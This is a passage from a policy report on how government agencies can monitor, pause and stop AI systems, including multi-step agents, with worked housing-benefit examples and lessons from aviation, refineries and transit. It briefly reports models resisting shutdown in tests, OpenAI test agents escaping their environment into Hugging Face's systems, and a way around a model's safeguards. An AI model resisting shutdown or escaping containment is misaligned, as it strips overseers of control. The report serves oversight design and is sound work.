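A 2020 executive order and a 2022 law required agencies to publish AI inventories. According to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, the SBA issued its first inventory in March 2026. The agency had adopted a machine-learning system in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes, but officials believed it had nothing to report for 2021 to 2023 because they had not looked for AI outside the office of the chief information officer. If that system wrongly flagged a business, the owner could not have learned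 from a public inventory that AI was involved.

In 2024 the Small Business Administration had an internal list of 21 AI uses and promised on its website to publish an inventory by December, but never did. Officials could not tell the Government Accountability Office why. Nobody had documented the key decisions, and the staff responsible had left. In February 2026 the agency was still working out who should take over their duties.

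The SBA also shows that an agency can order a very broad stop. In March 2025, it paused all its AI uses so that its new technology leadership could check them against new executive orders and priorities, and the pause was still in effect in April 2026. But managers can confirm a pause only for the systems they know about, and the SBA had overlooked one for years. It was also unclear what the pause covered. While it was in effect, the agency began seven pilot or pre-pilot projects and published them with 2025 operational dates. Officials told GAO that the pause still held because none of the projects yet involved end users.

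GAO recommended that the SBA adopt written procedures and assign responsibility for the inventory, and the agency agreed. A bill before the U.S. Congress would require the SBA to do so. Agreeing to a recommendation often achieves little on its own. In December 2023, GAO found incomplete and inaccurate data in agencies' inventories and made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on these and other AI requirements. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that agencies had carried out four of the 35 by July 2025. Some of the delay occurred because agencies could not write certain plans until the White House budget office issued its guidance.

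Auditors have found a similar gap in the Netherlands. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), central government bodies told the Netherlands Court of Audit about 433 AI systems, including experiments. Only about 5% of them appeared in the country's public algorithm register, and the bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use. Unlike the SBA's auditors, the court relied on what the bodies reported, so it could have missed systems they had overlooked.

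Most countries do not require governments to disclose their own AI systems. In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) assessed the policies of 135 countries up to September 2025. They found that 58% had some framework on the transparency of AI systems, but only 18% required governments to disclose their own. They conclude that governments regulate transparency without applying the same standard to their own use of AI in areas such as welfare, policing and migration.

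The two figures don't fully separate rules for companies from rules for the state, because a general transparency framework may also cover public bodies. The 58% also includes non-binding policies, and in 60% of the cases the researchers found no evidence that anyone was implementing the framework. A disclosure law also doesn't guarantee that agencies disclose their systems. Adams and colleagues name the Netherlands, Canada and Colombia as notable examples, yet the Dutch register listed very few of the government's AI systems when the auditors checked it.

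### Contracts that leave the agency without control

An agency that knows which AI systems it has may still depend on a provider to inspect or change them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases and 44 related contracts and agreements at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

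Maven, a military system that analyses images to identify possible targets, began without well-defined requirements because the Department of Defense wanted it quickly. Officials later found they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables because the contracts had not specified them. They are adding performance measures to later contracts.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had a different problem with a tool that helped local communities write disaster plans. To meet its deadlines, FEMA ordered the tool under an existing contract, which limited the AI terms it could include, so it could not require the vendor to test the tool further after the award. If FEMA staff had suspected a fault, they would have had to test the tool themselves or rely on the vendor to do it voluntarily. DHS told GAO in February 2026 that FEMA had retired the tool.

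An agency can acquire AI without deciding to buy it. The General Services Administration bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that the agency had not asked for. GAO warns that in such cases the contract may contain no terms on AI, which leaves the agency exposed to higher costs and to *model drift*, a decline in a system's reliability over time. The agency also misses the first intervention point in the system's life, because no official specifically approved the AI feature.

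GAO does not report whether the agencies had logs of what the systems had done, received notice when vendors changed the systems, or had a contractual right to suspend them. Without this information, it is hard to judge whether an agency could stop a system. The housing agency would need all three to deal with its back-pay fault.

Logs would let staff find everyone the fault affected. If only the provider has a record of which payslip lines the software counted as regular income, the agency can correct future cases but needs the provider's help to identify past refusals caused by the fault. Without that help, it would have to reopen thousands of files or wait for applicants to complain.

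Change notices matter because a test result applies only to the version tested. Suppose the agency confirms in March that the software handles back pay correctly, and the provider installs an update in April that brings the fault back. Reviewers who remember the March result may be less suspicious than if nobody had tested the software.

An agency can usually suspend software without anyone's permission, but it may have to keep paying for it while also paying staff to do the work. Suspending it for only some cases is harder. If the provider controls the settings, the agency can't switch the software off for just one group, such as applicants with back pay, so its manager has to choose between stopping 10,000 decisions and stopping none.

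Knowledge about faults can also get lost inside the government. FEMA staff found that a model for assessing storm damage from aerial images had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but did not document the finding, and GAO warned that colleagues using the same contract elsewhere might not learn of it. None of the four agencies had a policy requiring officials to record such lessons, but all four agreed to adopt one.

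### No measurement, no trigger

NASA's unfinished monitoring and ICE's missing plan for Mobile Fortify can leave managers without a reason to pause a system, even when they have full authority to do so. Without monitoring, that reason usually has to come from a scandal or a lawsuit.

Even agencies that want to measure how well an AI system works find it difficult. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed about the challenges of buying AI had trouble choosing ways to test it, before or after purchase. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests don't exist because AI services vary so much. Each agency therefore has to decide what counts as an error in its own work.

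The Department of Veterans Affairs tested a system that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, and compared it with what the department already had. Based on that comparison, officials decided the improvement did not justify the cost and retired the system in January 2023, before it entered production. Stopping was easy at that stage because nobody depended on the system yet.

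The agency has to choose a threshold for a running system, and every threshold has a drawback. Suppose an official at the housing agency checks 300 randomly chosen software proposals each month. At the usual error rate of 4%, she will find about 12 wrong ones. If an update raises the rate to 6%, she will find about 18, while the software makes 200 more errors a month across all files.

A rule to pause the software whenever she finds 18 or more errors would catch this deterioration in its first month only about half the time, and would cause a false alarm in about 6% of normal months. A lower threshold would catch more problems but cause more false alarms. A larger sample would catch more problems with fewer false alarms, but would take more staff time. The agency can debate the threshold, but without one, a manager who sees 18 errors has no agreed way to show that the month is worse than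 usual.

### Seven reviewers or three

In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" in government after cuts to staff and contract support. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back.

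Rojas was talking about AI agents in IT and network security, not benefit claims. He said agents should have minimal privileges, and should run without a person only where the agency has a strong risk-management framework, has analysed its networks and monitors them continuously. This is one official's view, and Ajay Phogat, an adviser at CBP who spoke at the same event, favoured keeping humans in the loop. Still, Rojas openly described a drawback of human oversight that policies on it seldom mention.

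If the housing agency wants a reviewer to spend six minutes on each of its 10,000 monthly decisions, it needs 1,000 hours of reviewers' time a month. If each reviewer works 150 hours a month, the agency must employ seven.

| Time per file | Hours for 10,000 files | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 minutes | 450 | 3 |
| 6 minutes | 1,000 | 7 |
| 15 minutes, deciding without the software | 2,500 | 17 |

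If one of the seven reviewers leaves, the other six can review 9,000 files a month at the same pace. The agency then has to make 1,000 applicants wait, approve 1,000 proposals without review, or shorten every review to 5.4 minutes. Shorter reviews are the least visible choice, because every file still has a reviewer's name on it. If the agency keeps making that choice until only three reviewers remain, each review will last 2.7 minutes, even though nobody decided that was enough time.

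Staffing also limits the power to pause. With the software off, the agency would need about 17 people to decide every application by hand. With three, it would fall behind by more than 8,000 applications in the first month, so a manager with the authority to stop the system can hardly use it. Pausing the software only for applicants with back pay is far more practical. If there were 600 of them a month, deciding their cases by hand would take 150 hours, or one reviewer's working month. That would still slow down the review of everyone else, and it is possible only if the agency can switch the software off for one group.

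Agencies need people who understand the software as well as people to review its decisions. Officials at all five agencies in GAO's review of acquisitions reported limited access to experts such as data scientists. Staff working on a system that helps Veterans Affairs assess benefit claims said they struggled to set good criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical expertise. Without such experts, an agency may be unable to tell whether forty similar overrides are a coincidence or the result of a fault in the system.

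### The reviewer who takes the blame

When a decision goes wrong, the person whose name is on the file is the easiest to hold responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person takes the blame for a failure involving an automated system she had little control over, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

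One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, after which much of the blame fell on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room indicated only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators made mistakes while working with a misleading indicator that somebody else had designed.

The gaps described above can put a benefits reviewer in the same position. The agency gives her 2.7 minutes per file. The software shows a back payment as ordinary wages, the provider holds the logs, and nobody has told her about last month's update. She accepts the refusal, and the record shows that a human official reviewed the case and approved the decision. Similarly, under DHS's account of ELITE, in which officers validate every output before acting, a raid on the wrong address looks like an officer's failure to validate.

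The idea doesn't excuse a reviewer who had the time, evidence and power to override the system but ignored a letter explaining the back pay. An agency can judge whether a reviewer is at fault by asking what she could have seen and done in the time she had. At the October conference, Phogat compared using AI to giving a gun to a child: "you are still responsible for the consequences". On that view, whoever put the system to use remains responsible. At the housing agency, that means the officials who approved the software and set the reviewers' workload.

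Blaming the reviewer weakens the remaining intervention points. Once managers have attributed a wrongful refusal to a reviewer's carelessness, they have less reason to check whether the software made the same mistake in other files, so the fault goes uncorrected. Reviewers will also change their decisions to avoid punishment. They will accept more of the software's outputs if the agency punishes overrides that turn out badly, and override more often if it punishes them for missing wrongful refusals. The extra overrides may create more errors than they remove.

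## What changes when government systems act in several steps

Even a housing reviewer with 2.7 minutes per file sees a proposed refusal before it takes effect. She may not get that chance with an *AI agent*, an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks over several steps with limited supervision. A scoring tool produces a number or a recommendation, which doesn't affect the applicant until someone acts on it, whereas an agent can send the letter, change the record and stop the payment itself.

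*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives a commercial example in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that staff wanted, but it also repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. The shop lost money through many small transactions, and someone checking one sale at a time might have approved most of them.

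### An agent that suspends a payment

Suppose the housing agency has an agent follow up whenever a recipient's income rises. One woman's income doubles in March because her employer has given her back pay. The agent asks her by letter to send her payslips within 14 days, but the letter goes to an old address and she doesn't reply. The agent then takes three more steps within a few seconds.

| Step | Can the agency reverse it? | If the agent stops just after this step |
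|---|---|---|
| Asks for payslips | No, but it can send a correction | The deadline still runs, and nobody is expecting her reply |
| Records the higher income | Yes, if the file keeps the old figure | Other software goes on using the wrong income |
| Suspends her payment | Yes, but perhaps not before the rent is due | The suspension stays in force |
| Notifies the debt-recovery office | Only with that office's help | The office may demand repayment of earlier support |

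Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent takes 20 actions per case, counting every search and message, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 18% of cases (1 − 0.99²⁰) will contain at least one mistake. To match the 4% error rate of the agency's existing software, the agent would have to get 99.8% of its actions right. These figures are rough because they assume that mistakes are independent and that the agent never corrects one.

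A reviewer who approves the agent's plan before it begins could still miss the problem, because "ask for payslips, and suspend the payment if none arrive" sounds sensible and doesn't mention the old address. Experienced software developers also tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, according to research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026).

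She could instead approve every action. With 1,000 cases a month, that means 20,000 approvals. The agency's three reviewers would have 81 seconds for each, even if they did no other work.

Approving only the suspensions takes much less time. If there are 200 a month, spending 15 minutes on each takes 50 hours. But the reviewer comes in late and reads a file that the agent has already changed, which now shows a higher income and a recipient who failed to respond. She needs to see the original payslip data and whether the letter arrived.

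Mitchell and colleagues also suggest *batch review*, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and a person examines all the changes together. The housing agent could prepare the file change, the suspension and the notice, then hold all three until a reviewer has looked at them. The letter can't be part of this batch because the later steps depend on the reply to it.

### What a stop halfway leaves running

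Suppose the manager discovers the back-pay fault and orders a stop just after the agent has suspended the woman's payment. What happens next depends on which part of the system the manager switches off.

Perez distinguishes the model, which only produces text such as an instruction to suspend a payment, from the conventional software that carries out the instruction. That software needs a login to the payment system. If the agency revokes the login, the agent can't suspend any more payments, whatever text the model produces. Revoking the login is a better safeguard than telling the agent to stop, because some models have resisted shutdown in controlled tests, though nobody knows how common this would be in ordinary use.

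Revoking the login doesn't stop the agent from sending letters and changing files through its other logins. The payment system also keeps the suspensions it has already received, and the debt-recovery office still acts on the notices in its inbox. Perez points out that somebody must close each scheduled task and sent instruction that a halted agent leaves behind. The housing agency therefore needs a list of every unfinished case, and staff to work through it before the next rent day.

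Different organisations may also control different parts of a system. The provider can withdraw the model, a cloud company can cut off access to its computers, and the agency can close its own accounts, but each may be unable to stop the whole system alone. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents.

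An agent can also stop too easily. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. An agency has to make sure that only authorized people can stop its agents.

Deciding when to stop an agent is also hard, because it can drift beyond its task through steps that each look reasonable. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor detected about 95% of violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. The housing agent might take four steps in a few seconds, so the monitor would have to pause it automatically and then alert a person.

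### Approval units that look once

*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) uses six semi-structured interviews with German officials to examine how public bodies oversee digital projects. The officials worked at three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency.

Separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility had considerable power, including vetoes over projects. Project teams consulted them when something specific happened, such as a new project, a new kind of data, a new feature or a move to the next stage of deployment. After approval, officials did not generally treat oversight as a continuing task.

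This can work for software whose behavior changes little from month to month. At the housing agency, a provider's update that let the agent suspend payments would count as a new feature and should prompt a new review. But if the agent began combining its existing tools in an unforeseen way, the agency would have no event to send to the unit.

Interviewees often described relations between project and compliance teams as adversarial, and some had cut back projects before showing them to compliance staff. Those who had worked in teams where compliance staff helped manage the project reported more success.

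Schmitz and colleagues conclude that agents produce too many events for a separate unit to handle, so the departments that use the agents must do much of the oversight, with central coordination. But officials interviewed for the study said that staff outside the digital units had heavy workloads and few digital skills, and saw supervising imperfect tools as a burden.

Six interviews can't show how common these arrangements are, and all the participants came through a course on AI that the first author coordinated. They described oversight of existing digital projects. It is reasonable to infer that these structures will cope badly with agents, but the researchers did not observe this.

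Gardhouse and colleagues make a similar criticism of the EU AI Act, which assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it enters use and that its risks then stay fairly stable. They argue that intermittent monitoring leaves regulators poorly equipped to oversee agents or intervene in what they do.

### Supervisors who lose practice

Departments that oversee their own AI agents need staff who can still recognise mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", so they doubt that staff will keep this ability.

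An agent produces plans, messages and records of its actions faster than a person can read them, and it keeps asking for permission to continue. People start approving these requests without close attention, which the paper calls *approval fatigue*. The agent also does the work that used to teach them what a normal case looks like. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

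A reviewer who has calculated housing support by hand for ten years may recognise arrears immediately, but someone hired after the agency started using the agent may never have calculated a payment. The agency would still have the same number of reviewers, and its records wouldn't show that they had become less able to catch an error.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a provider counts approvals as successes and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn from hurried approvals to write confident summaries that people approve quickly. Better explanations might not help, because reviewers could skim those too.

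The paper argues for a position rather than reporting a new experiment. Much of its evidence comes from people writing essays with AI or programming with coding agents, and some of it is self-reported. Using AI to do a task may weaken a skill more than checking the AI's work does, so the evidence supports a warning about lost practice better than it supports the slogan. The paper also responds to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent's user must authorise actions while keeping track of a plan already in progress. This difference would make adapting harder, but not necessarily impossible.

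### The human as the "limiting factor"

Some officials think people should approve fewer steps. Ankur Saini, chief product and technology officer for several units of the US Department of Transportation, told a conference that for some uses he saw no option "but for the human to get out of the loop", according to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*. "Otherwise your human will always be your limiting factor," he said.

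Saini was talking about the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking companies. It handles about 500,000 inspections a year and expects that many fraudulent carriers escape them. An agent could start requests for documents and take over other low-risk tasks. Saini said agencies could hand "benign" decisions to agents, but that the government must be able to explain its decisions.

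Having a person approve every action an agent takes would create a bottleneck, but having them approve a single important step might not. If a person spent two minutes approving one document request per inspection, the work would need about nine full-time staff. If the agent took 20 actions per inspection and each needed the same approval, the work would need about 185.

The risk of a request also depends on what follows it. A letter asking for payslips does little harm if a person reads the file before anything else happens, but it is much more serious if the agent suspends a payment when nobody answers.

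Other officials were more cautious. Melody Bell, who runs an environmental management centre at the Department of Energy, said her staff would "never take the human being out of the equation". Officials from Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the FBI have also hesitated to adopt agents. The Department of Transportation was still considering the idea, so its experience can't yet settle the disagreement.

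### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

An agency may lose access to the model that runs its agent, even if it supervises the agent well. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from accessing two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had been public for three days. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers had access to it.

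Perez explains that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including American users whom the order did not target.

The government cited national security and pointed to a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which were meant to prevent misuse such as cyberattacks. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The directive is unpublished, so the government's reasons are known mainly through Anthropic, which opposed it.

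Anthropic replied that the method was narrow, that the demonstration had found only minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that no company can make safeguards perfect, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, and a government that believed a dangerous method was spreading would have had reason to act before completing a long process. Outsiders can't judge how dangerous the method was without seeing the evidence.

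When the stop took effect, sessions already using Fable 5 ended with an error, and new ones went to the user's default model or to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, the Estonian technology site AM.ee reported in *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. For a government AI agent, an error might leave a case half finished, and an automatic switch might let the agent continue with a model that the agency had never tested. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check which of their tools called the two models and what those tools did when a model was unavailable.

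The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 by 26 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July. The interruption lasted 19 days.

### How long agencies took to replace Claude

Fortune (2026) reported that on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. The Defense Department had wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The order tested how quickly agencies could replace a model, although no fault in an agency's system had prompted it.

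| Agency | What it used Claude for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Coding, by about 100 engineers | They moved to other tools "easily", a spokesman said |
| State | An internal chatbot for thousands of staff | It switched to another company's model within days |
| Office of Personnel Management | Drafting and decision support, still in testing | It stopped almost at once |
| NASA | One pilot chatbot and one planned | It had no clear substitute at first |
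| Health and Human Services | Department-wide access | It cut access at once, then began to work out what depended on Claude |
| Defense | Intelligence analysis, including in Maven | It took longer than the six months allowed |

Most of the civilian examples come from FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The State Department could switch models quickly because it had built its chatbot to work with several. It switched to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* called outdated, so staff kept a working chatbot, but probably a weaker one.

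The Defense Department had a harder task. In March, Fortune reported that Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised for classified work. It quoted Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, who said the leadership had a "whoa moment" when it realised how much it depended on one provider and had no alternative. People who spoke to Defense One (2026) in February estimated that replacing Claude could take twelve months or longer.

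Replacing Anthropic's model, Claude, was difficult partly because of what people had built around it. Maven, the military targeting system, used prompts and workflows that developers had made with Anthropic's coding tool. A source told Air Force Times that Palantir, which supplies Maven, would have to rebuild parts of the software. Some staff were delaying the change because they were still using Claude to create automated workflows, and developers were unhappy about losing their agents.

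On 11 September, after the six months had passed, the department was still moving classified work to other models and expected to finish by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It later confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff were still using Claude the week before that confirmation, and the BBC could not establish why the department had missed its deadline (relayed in TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*).

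An agent that carries out many steps will probably be harder to replace than a chatbot, because its instructions, connections and tests all depend partly on how one model behaves. The housing agency could keep a second model ready, but it would have to test the agent with both models. It would also need a way to handle urgent cases without either model.

### Little evidence from agents in government

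In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) classify agents separately from risk scores and chatbots. They examined recent, highly cited papers on public administration and digital government, and found that most described the AI system too vaguely to classify it. In 41% of the papers, the conclusions went beyond what the system studied could support.

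Santoro (2026) argues in an opinion piece, *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, that a person who reviews outputs at the end of a chain cannot correct choices built into the system earlier. The argument fits the housing agent well. But he includes Allegheny County's child-welfare tool among systems that do not wait for human approval, although call workers there decide whether to investigate. His most detailed example of an agentic system is set in an imaginary city, and he acknowledges that public administration has not yet fully adopted such systems.

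Agencies can't rely on suppliers to disclose safety test results. A review of 30 deployed agents, cited by Perez, found no disclosed results from internal safety tests for 25 of them.

Governments are nevertheless buying more of this technology. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a new agreement to supply Claude to US public bodies, though the Pentagon still excluded the company, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. Anthropic said Claude had helped a state government team deal with a ransomware attack in eight minutes instead of the usual two or three days. Nobody has independently verified that figure, and it doesn't show whether anyone could have caught a mistake in that time.

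## Designs for working intervention points, and what older safety fields teach

Agencies have little experience halting AI, but transit operators, refineries and airlines have relied on stop mechanisms for decades. Their accidents show which parts of these mechanisms tend to fail, although each field differs from a benefits office in important ways.

### A button that anyone may press

Steven McCluskey lay trapped on an escalator near Boston for more than twenty minutes, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026). Over a dozen people passed him, and nobody pressed the stop button or immediately called emergency services. The employee on duty was working through a checklist for opening the station.

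The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. In July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and this time someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes, Perez reports. The woman injured her hand.

The campaign may have helped, but the accidents also differed in other ways. In February riders passed on a parallel staircase, while in July the person who pressed the button was just ahead of the woman on the escalator, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). McCluskey's death had also been in the news, and City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) had told riders in that neighboring city to note where the buttons were before stepping on. After the second accident the transit authority praised the rider who pressed the button and repeated that any member of the public could do so (Elevator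 World's *MBTA Escalators Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026)).

Publicising a stop control also invites misuse. Washington's transit authority at first kept quiet about its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider. The fear had some basis, since a British rail operator counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018. These caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, about 19 minutes each.

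A housing agency could publicise how staff and applicants can report a suspected fault, but it shouldn't give all of them a stop button. People on the escalator could see a man in trouble, but a wrongful refusal looks like any other refusal. Pausing the software could also delay 10,000 applicants, while stopping an escalator inconveniences a few riders for minutes.

### Recommending a shutdown and ordering one

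An abrupt halt at a chemical plant can cause the leak or explosion it was meant to prevent, because the running process keeps heat and pressure under control. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order. The housing agency should also follow a set order, holding outgoing letters before it switches off the software. Otherwise, refusals already in the queue will still reach applicants.

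After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond in 2012, California changed its rules so that any refinery employee may recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. US federal law gives employees only the right to refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. California's rule gives more weight to what employees notice without letting every employee shut down a refinery. Perez gives no figures on how often employees have used the rule or whether it has prevented accidents.

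At the housing agency, a reviewer or call-centre worker could recommend a pause, and a senior official would have to reply. But a refinery worker may be able to smell gas, while a reviewer may see nothing odd about back pay, so the agency would also have to accept recommendations from applicants. A safe state is also easier to define for a plant than for a benefit.

Whoever receives the warning can still misread it. In 2014, staff at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar condensate problem. The chemical release that followed killed four workers. A housing manager might similarly attribute a run of overrides to one fussy reviewer.

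People who raise an alarm also need a reply. On the London Underground, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver but doesn't apply the brakes, because passengers can get out more safely at a platform. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park in 2013, the alarm worked as designed, but the passengers who pulled it saw no response, and about thirteen people climbed out onto the track. Reviewers who report a fault and hear nothing may also work around the problem, perhaps by entering whatever data makes the software give the answer they want.

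### Pilots who land when they should go around

A landing approach is *unstable* if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high shortly before touchdown. The rules then require the pilot to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. Pilots do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites.

Pilots have the controls, training, authority and a clear rule for abandoning an unstable approach, yet some land anyway. Giving an official the same may not be enough to make her order a stop. Most unstable approaches presumably end in an ordinary landing, which teaches pilots that ignoring the rule is usually harmless. A housing manager who lets a system run past its threshold for stopping, and sees no scandal follow, may draw the same conclusion. Aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

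The manager has days to decide and can consult colleagues, whereas a pilot may have seconds. In other respects her position is worse. Going around uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, but a pause may leave her with weeks of undecided applications. A pilot also shares the danger with the passengers, while the manager won't lose her own housing support.

### A named official and a record of what she decides

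In his Nextgov commentary, Arthur Sidney argues that each federal agency must give someone inside it the explicit right to halt or narrow a system, keep decision trails that others can audit, and sign contracts that preserve the agency's control.

AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* recommends setting oversight requirements separately for each system, because agencies may use technically similar systems differently. The housing agency might make its head of benefits responsible for overseeing the decision software and appoint a deputy who can act on faults found while she is on holiday.

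Amsterdam's decision to stop Smart Check shows that one official with authority can end a project that its developers want to continue. Robodebt shows the weakness of relying on authority alone, because the department that paused the scheme also wanted to resume it. The head of benefits may have promised the savings that a pause would eliminate.

Sidney's decision trail partly addresses this. It would record who approved the system, what limits they set, what changed later, and who chose to keep relying on it. If a reviewer recommended a pause and the head of benefits refused, she would have to sign the refusal and explain it. Officials might respond by writing as little as possible, or by ordering needless pauses to protect themselves. Sidney offers no evidence on how often either would happen.

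### Triggers that do not wait for a decision

The housing agency could pause its software after 20 overrides made for the same reason, or after 18 errors in a monthly sample of 300 files. Gaube and colleagues also list preset thresholds among the benchmarks overseers should use.

Process plants offer the best precedent. When a reading crosses a limit, their sensors and valves bring the plant to a defined safe state without waiting for an operator's approval. The aviation figure suggests that a threshold is much less effective when it only tells a person to act. Both comparisons support Perez's argument that a machine should stop itself before calling a person.

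People may change their behaviour once they know what the agency counts. If a twentieth override would send hundreds of cases to overworked reviewers, they have a reason to stop at nineteen. A random sample checked by someone outside the team is harder to manipulate, but it can miss a fault that affects very few people.

The agency could also make the housing software stop by default. Perez describes proposals for computer processors that stop working unless someone periodically renews their authorisation. Similarly, the software's approval could lapse every three months, shutting it down unless the head of benefits signed a renewal after seeing the latest error figures. But she might come to sign as routinely as her reviewers click "accept".

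### Planted errors and Green's burden of proof

An agency can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by giving them invented files with known errors. Suppose the housing agency mixes 50 of these into a month's work and reviewers catch 30. It would estimate that they catch 60% of such errors, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. After four months and 200 files, the margin would shrink to about seven percentage points either way. Reviewing the invented files takes just over two hours a month, but the agency must remove them before anyone sends a letter or a payment.

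The data fault in Allegheny County was an accidental test of this kind, and the call workers did well. Planted errors can therefore show either that review works or that it fails.

This test is limited because officials can only plant errors they have thought of. If nobody has considered back pay, reviewers could score well and still miss every error involving it. To measure how often reviewers overturn correct decisions, the agency also needs to include some correct files and check those results. And if managers use the results to punish individual reviewers, reviewers may start overriding anything that looks like a test.

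Planted errors could supply some of the evidence that Green wants agencies to produce before they adopt a system. He puts the burden of proof on the agency because he thinks people generally can't oversee algorithms as policies require. Before using an algorithm in staff decisions, the agency would have to publish a written justification and show enough evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves those decisions. The public would also have to review and approve the justification first. Under this rule, an algorithm that violates fundamental rights is unacceptable however good the reviewers are.

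Green's rule might have helped with Robodebt. The submission to ministers left out income averaging, and officials could have left it out of a public document too. But before the department sent the first demand, welfare lawyers would have had a chance to ask how it calculated debts.

Evidence gathered before adoption goes out of date. Reviewers in a short pilot haven't yet seen thousands of correct outputs, and the provider may later change the software. Approval should therefore expire unless the agency repeats the tests. A strict rule could also keep a worse process in place, because agencies seldom have to prove that their existing caseworkers decide well. When Amsterdam rejected its model, it went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Testing the old process alongside the new one would show whether rejecting the software helps applicants.

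### Rehearsing a stop and working without the software

Perez proposes two layers of protection. The first keeps it possible to stop an AI system. The companies that control parts of the system would have to maintain the means to stop those parts, a public agency could order an emergency interruption, and supervisors and independent evaluators would have enforceable access to the evidence. The second prepares for stops that fail or come too late, through a minimum level of service, delays before irreversible actions, and records that an AI agent cannot alter.

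He also wants a plan for interrupting the system, agreed before its use begins and binding on everyone needed to stop it. A rehearsal would show whether the plan works. If 600 applicants a month have back pay, about 29 of their files arrive each working day. At 15 minutes each, one reviewer could decide these by hand in a full day, so the housing agency could pause the software for this group for one day every three months. Officials could time the provider's response, check whether queued letters still went out, and see whether the reviewer could find the payslips she needed.

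The US government's order to stop using Claude was an unplanned test of this kind, and the Defense Department failed it by missing its six-month deadline. A drill could reveal such dependence on an AI system earlier, but it wouldn't show whether the official would order a real stop on ambiguous evidence. To test that, colleagues could give her invented complaints and error figures and ask what she would do.

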